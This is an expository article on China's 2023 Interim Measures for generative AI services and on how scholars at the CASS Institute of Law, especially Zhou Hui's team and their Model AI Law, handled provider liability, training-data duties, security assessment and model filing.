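# CASS Institute of Law scholars on China's 2023 generative AI rules

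## The 2023 rules and the scholars who commented on them

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to chatbots and similar services open to the Chinese public. Companies, lawyers and academics had publicly debated the flaws of a stricter draft released in April, and regulators accepted several of their points in the final text. Scholars at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, took part in the wider debate about how China should regulate AI. One of them, Zhou Hui, led a team that published its own complete draft of an AI law on the day the Interim Measures took effect.

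### From the April draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote the draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the CAC, founded in 2014, as "one organization with two nameplates" because it belongs to the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government. Its main work has always been controlling online content, though it has also taken on cybersecurity and data policy. By 2023 it had already led work on two sets of rules on algorithms, one for the recommendation systems that choose what users see and one for "deep synthesis", the official term for content that software generates or alters. The CAC finalised the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). The rules technically covered most generative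 AI, but their drafters had been concerned about deepfakes, and CAC officials decided the rules were inadequate.

The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, as DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, noted at the time. According to the order printed at the head of the official Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC office meeting approved the measures on 23 May. The order is dated 10 July and carries the names of the heads of seven bodies: the CAC, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The measures were published on 13 July, according to both the US Air Force's Air University and *平衡与发展*, by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, Duan,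 Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023). Accounts that give 10 July as the publication date are using the date on the order.

The CAC approved the rules thirteen days after the comment period ended, which left little time to read submissions and rewrite the regulation. But the order gives no date for the other six bodies' consent, so the wording may have changed again in June. Any claim that a particular comment led to a particular change has to account for this timing.

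The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. One practical effect of this low rank is that the Interim Measures create no licence themselves. Under Article 23, a company needs a licence for a generative AI service only where a statute or administrative regulation already requires one. The word "interim" fits a pattern the Carnegie Endowment describes, in which Chinese regulators quickly issue rules for a new technology, watch how they work and then issue more to adjust them.

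The April draft cited three statutes as its legal basis, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The side-by-side table in Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows that the final Article 1 adds a fourth, the Science and Technology Progress Law. Lawyers tend to read this addition as a friendly gesture towards developers, and it probably was one, but the same article also added national security and the public interest to its stated purposes. The draft had also already opened with the aim of stimulating "healthy development", as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

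Article 3 went further, committing the state to give development and security equal weight and to supervise generative AI in an "inclusive and prudent" way (包容审慎), with rules graded by type of service and level of risk. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Kobe University study of the episode, writes that before 2020 this phrase was the policy formula under which China's large internet platforms escaped almost all antitrust enforcement. Chinese companies would have known what it meant. Articles 5 and 6, also new, encourage applications, domestic chips and software, shared computing power and the opening of public data.

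The change to scope had more direct consequences. The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products and provided services to the public in mainland China, but it did not define "the public". Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, asked whether this included a service licensed to a single private firm for in-house use, or an open-source model that anyone could download. The final Article 2 settles much of this by excluding companies, universities, research institutes and industry bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun's marked-up comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows the words for "research and development" struck out of the article's first sentence.

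How big a retreat this was depends on how one reads the draft. In a widely circulated English translation, the draft covered anyone who either developed AI products or served the public, so a laboratory with no users would have had to comply. Sun and Zeng think this translation is misleading. They read the Chinese draft as covering only those who did both. If they are right, the final Article 2 mostly clarified the existing scope. Duan and colleagues see a larger change, writing that the drafters adopted public comments here and greatly reduced the burden on companies still building a model. Either way, a firm that trains a model in private is exempt only until it opens the model to the public.

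In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng compare the penalties in the two versions. The draft allowed the authorities to suspend or terminate the service of providers who refused to cooperate or committed serious violations, and to fine them 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 21 of the final text drops the fine and the power to terminate. Under it, the authorities first apply the penalties in the four statutes named in Article 1 and in other laws and administrative regulations. The Interim Measures' own penalties apply only where those contain none. They are a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem, and suspension of the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Providers still risk fines, because the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information have their own, separate from the one the CAC had proposed.

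Kawashima suspects the text softened so quickly because of a fight inside the state. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six more bodies signed the final order, including several that promote technology and industry, and a new clause in Article 16 protects their jurisdictions. He also points to 28 April 2023, when the draft was still open for comment. That day the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to general-purpose AI, for an innovation ecosystem and, last in the sentence, for attention to preventing risks. Kawashima thinks this sentence was probably aimed at the draft.

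An official question-and-answer text on the rules partly supports him. The Fushun government's copy, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists carrying out the leadership's instructions as the first reason for making the rules, then quotes the Politburo sentence in full. Sun and Zeng put more weight on outside comment, and judge that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts. Both explanations can be true, but an official document supports the first, while the second rests mainly on the resemblance between what critics asked for and what they got.

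### Provider, security assessment and filing

Most of the duties in the Interim Measures fall on the "provider". Article 22 defines this as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface that lets other firms build the model into their own products. A start-up that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is a provider, and so is the company that trained the model if it sells access to the public. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a later set of expert comments, Qiheng Chen criticised the rules for grouping upstream and downstream companies together. Much of the argument over who is responsible for a chatbot's output depends on this definition.

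A security assessment is an examination of a service's risks, with a report for the authorities. The CAC introduced it in 2018 for blogs, chat services and other sites with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization". Kawashima says its purpose is to stop harmful information from spreading and keep the power to mobilise people from getting out of control. Article 17 of the Interim Measures uses the same phrase as the legal test for which generative AI services must undergo an assessment and make a filing.

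Filing (*bei'an*) means registering an algorithm with the regulator, and on paper it is a notification rather than a licence. The CAC built the registry for its rules on recommendation algorithms and then reused it. According to Sheehan, developers submit a security self-assessment and information on how they trained and deployed the algorithm, including the datasets, and the CAC publishes a limited version of the filing once registration succeeds.

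### CASS and the ways scholars comment

CASS answers to the State Council and covers the social sciences and humanities, including law. It is easy to confuse with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which does natural science and engineering. When the CAC wanted technical advice on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2019, it had an industry alliance set up a committee. The Carnegie Endowment lists the committee's leaders as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CASS is not on that list or in Sheehan's summary of who contributes ideas to AI rulemaking, which singles out CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University. The lawyers at CASS have access to rulemaking more through legislation than through technical standards.

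Chinese legal scholars can comment on a draft rule by writing to the regulator during the comment period, speaking at conferences, or publishing journal articles. In June 2023, Sun and Zeng were inferring what the submissions to the regulator probably contained from public statements by companies and lawyers. Renmin University in Beijing held a conference about two weeks after the April draft appeared, where, according to Kawashima, a Baidu vice-president and a CAICT engineer both attacked the draft's requirement that content be accurate. Journal articles allow a fuller argument but can hardly appear within a one-month comment period.

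The tone of commentary changes once a rule is final. Regulators publish "expert interpretations" that explain and usually defend the text. Sun and Zeng cite one from the CAC's own WeChat account, which supported leaving companies' internal use of generative AI outside the rules. Newspapers also interview academics. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong 2023), published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* two weeks after the rules took effect, quotes Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, who both approve of them. Interviews like these show how supporters of an official text want it to be understood, but they are poor evidence of what scholars had wanted changed.

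The most ambitious form is the model statute, a complete law that a group of academics drafts and offers to the legislature. According to DigiChina, some of these drafts feed directly into official work and others go nowhere. A government office asked a team at CASS, which included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua, to work on personal data protection. The team produced a draft law in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021, because by then both the technology and the surrounding law had changed too much.

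Zhou Hui, a different person from Zhou Hanhua, was deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office in 2023. He also led a project there on how to regulate AI and review its ethics, according to DigiChina. A report on generative AI from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists him under the Institute of Law as a member of the conference's AI working group, alongside people from Huawei, Intel and NetEase. The report is a collective document, so it doesn't show his own opinions.

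It is harder to establish whether he or his colleagues at the Institute commented on the April draft itself. The critics Kawashima names came from Baidu and CAICT. Sun and Zeng mention seven Chinese scholars who proposed limiting the security assessment to services that actually influence public opinion, but give neither their names nor their institutions, so placing any of them at CASS would be a guess. No 2023 interview with Zhou about the rules has turned up. The strongest evidence of his views that year is a text he co-wrote.

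That text is the Model AI Law, which the CASS-led team published on 15 August 2023. Kawashima describes its drafters as specialists from CASS and leading universities. The first version has 73 articles in seven chapters. The State Council had said in its legislative plan for the year that it would work towards an AI law, and the team offered its draft as a reference for that work, with a revised version to follow. The draft has no official standing, and The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practising lawyers, classes it as an academic proposal without legal effect.

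## Who is responsible for what an AI service produces

The Model AI Law appeared a month after the final text of the Interim Measures, too late to be a comment on the April draft. But Zhou's team had to decide, as the CAC did, who should be responsible for what a chatbot writes and for the data behind it. Comparing the three texts duty by duty shows which solution the team preferred, though rarely why, because a statute gives rules without reasons. Zhou explained more of his reasoning in a 2024 journal article.

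### The provider as producer

Article 5 of the April draft held a provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. This applied even to firms that only offered a programming interface through which others generated text or images. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) called the obligation "extremely onerous" that June, because a provider would have to answer for everything that any user generated with the system.

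The obligation survived, and Han Kun's comparison shows that it moved to Article 9, under which providers bear "according to law" the responsibility of a producer of online information content, an existing legal category. Kawashima describes the CAC's rules on online content, in force since March 2020, which set standards for such producers and ban material such as incitement to subversion, terrorism and pornography. Providers can therefore look up what their responsibility consists of, which was much less clear in the draft, but they are hardly less responsible to the regulator than before.

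Liability to people harmed by the content is less settled. An author is liable for their own words, while a website that hosts other people's words is usually liable only if it fails to act against them. Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that China's AI rules don't distinguish providing content from providing a service, so it is unclear which liability rules apply. For copyright, he would treat AI platforms as service providers and apply the rules for hosts by analogy.

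The final text also extended the content rules in Article 4, which in the draft applied only to providers of generative AI, to the people who use it. A user who gets a chatbot to produce something illegal now breaks the rules too.

Zhou's team agreed with that change. Article 14 of their Model AI Law covers developers, providers and users. In the Chinese original that accompanies DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), Article 14's list of banned content repeats the one in the final Measures almost word for word. But the team left out the producer clause. Article 7 makes developers, providers and users each responsible for their own activities.

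### Training data and accuracy

Article 7 of the draft required providers to be able to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Probably no company could have met this standard, because large language models learn from enormous collections of text that include novels, arguments and mistakes. The final Article 7 instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve the data's quality and strengthen those four properties, so a company that takes such measures can comply even if its data still has flaws.

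The CAC made two other changes to the same article. The draft banned training data containing material that infringed intellectual property. The final text instead forbids providers to infringe intellectual property, which leaves open whether training on a copyrighted book is infringement. It also requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, so a start-up that builds on another company's model has to check where the model came from, even if it trains nothing itself.

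"Effective measures" is vague, but national standard GB/T 45652-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, fills in some of the detail. It sets security requirements for collecting, preparing and using the data for a model's initial training, and has a separate chapter on fine-tuning data. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so companies can in principle meet the legal duty in another way.

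The Model AI Law contains no guarantee of data quality either. Article 37 requires developers to take "necessary measures" against harmful bias when they process and label training data, which is about as demanding as the final Measures. The Measures, however, place the duty on the provider rather than the model's developer.

In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how companies should govern the risks of their foundation models, Zhou Hui (2024) later gave a reason that would support the softer wording. He writes that developers may miss bias and errors in their data, and the model then behaves in ways nobody foresaw. He was not discussing the April draft, but if he is right, a guarantee would have required companies to certify something they could not know.

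The rules on the accuracy of a chatbot's answers changed in the same way as those on data. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, a requirement that the speakers from Baidu and CAICT criticized at the Renmin conference. The final Article 4 requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. The CAC also narrowed the draft's ban on false information to "false and harmful information" and other content that statutes or administrative regulations prohibit. On a natural reading, a provider is no longer in breach because its chatbot gets a date wrong.

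Zhou's team went further than the regulators by leaving a general duty of accuracy out of their text, though they kept the ban on false and harmful information.

### Identity checks, disclosure and correction

Article 9 of the draft required providers to collect users' real identities. The final text replaces this with a service agreement between providers and registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties. Kawashima points out that Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already obliges network operators to ask users who they are, and cites a commentary that finds it unclear whether the deletion has any effect. The Model AI Law has no identity rule, but because the Cybersecurity Law already has one, the omission is not evidence of opposition to real-name registration.

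The main change to disclosure was in who receives the information. Under Article 17 of the draft, the authorities could make providers supply any information that might affect users' trust and choices, including the source, size, type and quality of the training data, the rules for human labelling and the underlying algorithms. Under Article 19 of the final text, providers explain much the same things during inspections to officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Users learn only which people, occasions and purposes the service is meant for.

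Zhou's team partly returned to protecting users. Under Article 35 of the Model AI Law, providers must tell people a service's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism, and how to seek redress, before they start using it. Where a service has a major impact on a user's rights, Article 36 lets the user demand an explanation of how the service reaches decisions and complain if the explanation is unreasonable. The team did not restore the draft's rule, since neither article gives users a right to know what data went into the model.

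The last duty applies after a chatbot produces something unlawful. The draft gave providers three months to retrain or otherwise change the model so that it would not generate the same content again. Article 14 of the final text sets no such deadline, but requires providers to promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The reporting duty is new. Cai judged the final text's obligations more restrained overall, which is fair for data and accuracy but fits this article less well.

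Article 34 of the Model AI Law covers security defects and incidents, which may or may not include a harmful answer. When an incident occurs, the provider must act at once and inform the developer, who must investigate. If the problem arose during development, the developer must warn every other provider and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. The Interim Measures have no similar procedure because they do not treat developers as a separate category.

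### Developers and providers in the Model AI Law

Much of the Model AI Law's fourth chapter consists of duties to cooperate. When a user demands an explanation under Article 36, the provider must answer and the developer must help. Article 38 requires both to run their own risk management. The developer's must cover design, data collection, training and testing, and the developer must give its risk records to the provider so that the provider can manage risks too.

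Qiheng Chen, commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this major progress over the Interim Measures. Providers who market a product would still carry most of the responsibility, but they often can't explain or assess a model without information from the company that trained it. Chen thought the duty to assist would stop developers from using contract terms or claims of business secrecy to avoid responsibility. He may have been too optimistic about secrecy, because Article 38 requires developers to hand over their records only if trade secrets stay protected, and a developer who wanted to withhold something would surely cite that condition.

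The definitions pose a bigger difficulty. The Chinese text of Article 71 defines developers as those who engage *only* (仅) in research and development activities such as designing algorithms and training models. In the English version, the term "refers only to" people who conduct such activities. Under the Chinese text, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it, as OpenAI and Baidu do, is a provider and not a developer.

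Read literally, this definition would exempt the companies that Article 43 is aimed at. The article places special duties on the developers of foundation models, which are models that others can adapt to many uses. They must manage security risks, set fair terms of use, help the businesses that build on their model and publish a yearly social responsibility report. They must also set up an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise development. The team is very unlikely to have intended the exemption, because Article 43 also requires these companies to cut off developers and providers who seriously break the law, and a company that only did research would have no service to cut off. The exemption looks like a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers would find it quickly.

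Chen himself objected that the Model AI Law treats open-source models like all others, even though the people who release them may be researchers who can't afford continuing compliance work. He also thought open-source models were important for spreading knowledge and putting competitive pressure on dominant firms, which tend to keep their best models to themselves.

The text supports Chen's criticism. Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but under Article 71 anyone who provides AI to the public is a provider, even if they don't charge for it. A graduate student who put a model online for free would have to audit it at least every two years and keep risk records for three years. Chen was writing about version 1.0, which the team revised in April 2024, so his criticism may not apply to later versions.

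### A defamatory answer under the three texts

Suppose a small firm runs a public chatbot on a model it rents from a larger company through a programming interface. A user asks about a local accountant, and the chatbot's reply includes a made-up conviction for fraud.

Under the April draft, both firms were providers and bore the responsibility of the producer. They had three months to stop the model from repeating the claim, by retraining it or finding another fix. The small firm could filter the chatbot's answers, but it could not retrain a model it did not own. The draft had no rule for dividing the work or the responsibility between them.

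Under the Interim Measures, the small firm is clearly a provider. The larger company may not be, because it may sell access only to other businesses and not to the public. A provider must stop the output promptly, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The accountant can use the complaints channel that Article 15 requires every provider to set up.

She cannot get compensation under the Measures, nor could she have under the draft. She would have to sue under general civil law, where it matters a great deal whether the court treats the chatbot's answer as the firm's own content. If a court extended Xiong's analogy from copyright to reputation, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the firm took the necessary measures, especially after she complained. Chinese scholars are still working on the problem. The March 2026 issue of Caijing Faxue, the law journal that published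 Zhou's article, opens with a piece by Cheng Xiao on liability when generative AI harms someone's reputation.

The Model AI Law would have given the accountant a claim. Under Article 66, developers and providers who have not fulfilled their duties under the law must pay for damage to personal rights, unless they can prove that they were not at fault. This burden of proof would help her because she has no access to either firm's records and could hardly prove carelessness. The court would base the award on her loss or on the firms' gain or, if it could establish neither, on the circumstances.

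How much it helps her depends on the condition about unfulfilled duties. If she must first prove that a firm neglected its risk management, she again needs its records. She could argue instead that the false answer was itself the breach, because Article 14 forbids anyone who develops, provides or uses AI to infringe another person's reputation. Each firm would then have to show that it had taken proper care. Article 66 has no rule for dividing the damages if neither firm could show this.

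### Zhou's case for governing through platforms

In his 2024 article, Zhou focuses on the larger of these two firms. He calls such companies foundation model platforms because they package a model for end users and for other businesses to build on. He wants them to govern safety themselves, alongside the state, because they know their models better than any regulator and can react faster to a flaw. Any defect they leave in a model also passes to every product that others build with it.

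Zhou then lists six obstacles, which together make a fairly strong case against relying on the platforms. The platforms are private companies without legal authority to govern anyone, and the outside experts they invite may have little power over decisions. Their ethical principles are so abstract that two companies can both endorse "fairness" and mean different things by it. Safety testing uses a great deal of computing power, which small firms may not be able to afford. Nobody can foresee every risk of a model that people use in medicine, finance and law, and an outside audit can become a formality that adds cost and finds nothing. When harm occurs, victims struggle to trace who was responsible and often have no effective remedy.

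The last obstacle Zhou identifies is the platforms' self-interest. Platforms work hard against plainly illegal content and leaks of personal data, because these threaten their income and reputation. He expects them to do much less about subtle bias, or about content whose truth is hard to establish, where the law draws no clear line and policing is expensive. The 2023 change to the accuracy duty left such a gap. The draft set a clear standard that was impossible to meet, and its replacement, "effective measures", is easier to satisfy on paper.

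Zhou's first remedy is outside pressure. He wants the state to turn the essential ethical principles into legal duties and technical standards, and offers the revised Model AI Law as a reference. Version 2.0, as he describes it, requires foundation model developers to manage risks, models and data, commit the necessary resources to safety, and act against violations by those who build on their models. He also wants bodies that include scholars and consumer representatives to inspect the platforms regularly, and auditors to publish their findings.

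Zhou's second remedy is tax relief for spending on safety. A group of scientists proposed in 2023 that developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, which Zhou thinks would be a heavy burden for companies whose costs are already huge. He suggests relief modelled on existing Chinese rules that let firms deduct part of what they spend on equipment for environmental protection and workplace safety. The spending would have to meet national standards, and companies would have to disclose it truthfully, in more detail to the government than to the public. He wants the relief to favour problems that platforms neglect, so that it does not just pay them for what they already do. He also calls for better safety tools, organised attack exercises to find weaknesses, and training for users.

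The tax proposal is the most original part of the article and follows directly from his point about self-interest, though he suggests no rate. His account of what the companies already do is weaker because it relies heavily on their own announcements, even though the article warns about their motives. He is more cautious about compensation than his team was a year earlier. He writes that the law should define the harm, the responsible party and the basis of liability, but he does not repeat the position in Article 66 that the companies should have to prove they were not at fault.

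## Security assessment, filing and the proposed permit list

Security assessment and filing affect when a company can open a chatbot to the public, while most of the duties described so far apply once it is running. Zhou Hui's team moved furthest from the regulators on this point. Its Model AI Law would let most services launch without waiting for officials, but a few would need a permit before development began.

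### The public-opinion test

The test began with websites where people talk to one another. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at Han Kun, traced its history in August 2023. The CAC used an early version in October 2017, in rules on new technology at online news services. Article 2 of the 2018 rules, which the CAC issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, covers blogs and chat services, as well as short video, livestreaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities.

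Under the 2018 rules, providers carry out the assessment themselves and are responsible for the result. They must assess such a service when they launch it, when new technology or a large rise in users greatly changes its influence, when illegal content spreads despite their safeguards, or when the CAC or the police demand an assessment in writing.

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms kept the test and added filing. Article 24 let providers launch a service first and submit their filing documents within ten working days. Article 25 then gave the authorities 30 working days to respond.

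Neither the algorithm rules nor the Interim Measures define "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization". Xie and Zhao advised companies to read the phrase broadly. In their experience, a service might meet the test if it was open to the general public, even indirectly, or if users could comment or post. These criteria fit chatbots slightly awkwardly, because a chatbot answers each user privately. But a company whose chatbot gives millions of people similar answers can clearly influence opinion, so the broad reading is defensible.

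### From Article 6 to Article 17

Under Article 6 of the April draft, anyone who wanted to offer generative AI to the public first had to submit a security assessment to the national CAC under the 2018 rules, and also had to file the algorithm. This applied whether or not the service met the test.

Han Kun's comparison shows that the CAC removed much of this. Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers only services that meet the public-opinion test, which is roughly what the seven scholars mentioned by Sun and Zeng had asked for. The article drops the word "before" and no longer requires providers to submit the assessment to the CAC. They must only "carry out" an assessment under "relevant national regulations". The filing duty stayed the same.

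These concessions were large on paper, but the first changes little if nearly every public chatbot meets the test anyway. The reference to "relevant national regulations" also left companies unsure which assessment they had to do. The lawyers Xie and Zhao counted three, run by the CAC, the police and the industry ministry, and could not say whether the authorities would merge them. Companies submitted the reports required by the 2018 rules through a police website, even though the CAC had co-written those rules.

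### How filing became approval before launch

The CAC created a second procedure that Article 17 does not describe. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, an online process that the lawyers described as largely a formality. If the product is generative AI for the public, the company then goes through a longer procedure that lawyers call "large-model filing". It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that the provincial cyberspace office can use to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts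 the model and they test it again.

No company formally fails. One of the lawyers pointed out that a company can always change its model and try again, but this can go on for a long time, and the CAC publishes only the successes.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made registration work more like a licence. The interviews support Sheehan on the main point but are less reliable on the details, because the lawyers contradicted each other about who starts the procedure and whether provincial offices do the testing or just forward documents.

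Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compare the Chinese system with Britain's register of government algorithms and also classify it as approval before market entry. They found no explicit legal basis for the consultations and testing outside the online system. This is a weakness because Article 23 of the Interim Measures leaves licensing to statutes and administrative regulations.

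The procedure restores much of what the CAC had deleted from the April draft. In the summer of 2023, according to Bit Wise, some lawyers called it "security assessment 2.0" because the authorities were returning to the type of assessment cited in the draft. A company that read only the final text would have expected to assess itself, but officials would have tested its model before launch, much as Article 6 of the draft had suggested.

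App stores make the requirement hard to avoid. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licence. Some stores now require an algorithm registration number before they list a new app. Filing can also bring subsidies. Pi and colleagues cite some in Shenzhen of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

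Some Chinese scholars would like to make filing a notification again. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a journal article on how filing works and where it should go, proposes that the authorities receive documents, check that the procedure is in order, and supervise companies through random inspections and other checks that consider each company's record. This would fit the word "filing" better, but officials could no longer stop a bad model before the public used it.

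### The 2025 standard and the number of filed services

At first, companies had little guidance on what the assessment should contain. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on this. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University called the document the first attempt by a national body to set out the substance of an algorithm security assessment, though it was not binding.

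Its successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. The standard is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion test, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026).

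The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to spreading false and harmful information, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

To test for these risks, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Before it collects training data from a source, it must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

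Companies need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, which stops them from passing by making their chatbots refuse every awkward question. The second set must cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, unless the model is specialised and does not deal with them.

The standard is now the test that matters most to a company seeking approval. Its listed drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not CASS.

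The CAC had filed 190 models by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, including 446 filed that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. The registry for ordinary algorithm filings held 5,822 entries in November 2025, by Pi and colleagues' count.

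The CAC has made the procedure lighter for firms that build on other companies' models. A firm whose application directly calls a filed model, such as through a programming interface, only has to register the application with the local cyberspace office. The CAC has recorded 955 such registrations, according to its notice. Every application already online must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

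Filing may also have become faster. Xie and Zhao wrote in 2023 that even the ordinary algorithm filing usually took two to three months, despite the 30-working-day limit, because companies often had to correct their documents. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that individual guidance had cut the average time for large-model filing there to two months, according to a brief news report on their press conference, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

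### Permits for a few, filing for everyone else

Zhou's team wrote its position on assessment and filing into the Model AI Law. Article 23 of the English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), requires a government permit for AI products and services on a negative list and only filing for all others.

Article 44 drops the public-opinion test and requires every provider not on the permit list to file, so even a firm that sells AI software for planning factory shifts would have to do so. Filing would cover far more companies than it does under the Interim Measures, but the requirements for each would be much lighter.

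A provider would have ten working days after starting the service to submit its details and a safety self-assessment. Article 45 requires the authority to register complete documents within 30 working days and to request missing ones within ten. The article does not let the authority withhold a filing number because it objects to the chatbot's answers. This procedure is close to the 2022 algorithm rules as written, and it would end pre-launch approval for most services.

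The drawback is that the authority would depend on what companies wrote about themselves. A self-assessment that officials check only for completeness would do little about the self-interest that Zhou's 2024 article describes. Article 64 lets officials cancel a filing based on false or concealed information, but they would first have to discover the problem.

The team was stricter than the CAC about products on the list. Article 24 requires a company to get a permit before it begins research and development on such a product, or provides it. The Interim Measures exempt work on models that the public can't use, but under Article 24 a private laboratory would need a permit to start work on a listed product. Article 63 sets a fine of up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue for working without a permit.

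Only a legal entity established in China could apply, and the person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. Article 25 also requires specialist staff; systems for quality management, data security and ethics review; technical safeguards; emergency plans; and enough money and facilities for the work. The authority would have ten working days for an initial review of the application and 45 days after accepting it to decide, which it could extend by ten days. It would have to give written reasons for a refusal.

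Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a DigiChina forum on the draft, includes some of the team's reasons. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the English translation, summarises the drafters' explanatory note, in which they present the negative list as a way to balance safety and development, with safety as a non-negotiable minimum. Another contributor quotes Wang Jun, one of the drafters, as saying that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment".

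Wang makes a good argument against large-model filing as Bit Wise found it in 2024, when the procedure kept changing and lawyers disagreed about how it worked. The argument is less convincing when applied to the negative list, because the draft does not say what is on it.

### What belongs on the list, and who decides

Jason Zhou thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents, which the draft left to regulators. The draft also didn't explain how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi, another contributor, warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, which the draft was meant to avoid. She found no criteria for what should go on the list.

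That last criticism goes slightly too far, because Article 23 does contain criteria. The authority must consider how important an AI product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained and used it. But these criteria are poorly suited to the purpose. They fit a system that runs a power grid better than a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice while working as its developer built it. An official could use them to list almost any important product, or to leave out a harmful but unimportant one.

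Article 73 of the draft partly addresses the worry about uncertainty by requiring the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, which would give companies time to prepare. But legislators might have to vote on the law without knowing even roughly how many permits a year it would require.

Article 12 would make a new National AI Office responsible for AI development and management. Shi explained the idea with a Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water, which describes several agencies claiming authority over the same thing. She doubted that a new office would be enough. China's personal information law had put the CAC in charge of coordination, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others still divided the work among themselves. In her view, the office would need concrete powers of its own, and the existing agencies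 would have to lose some of theirs.

The draft meets the first of Shi's conditions fairly well. Article 51 lets the responsible body make rules, monitor risks and investigate violations, and Article 61 lets it impose fines. The draft does much less to meet the second condition. Article 12 provides for other departments to "closely cooperate" but takes no power away from any of them. Qiheng Chen raised a harder problem in the same forum, arguing that to set the new office's boundaries, legislators would have to decide which AI harms existing laws cannot deal with.

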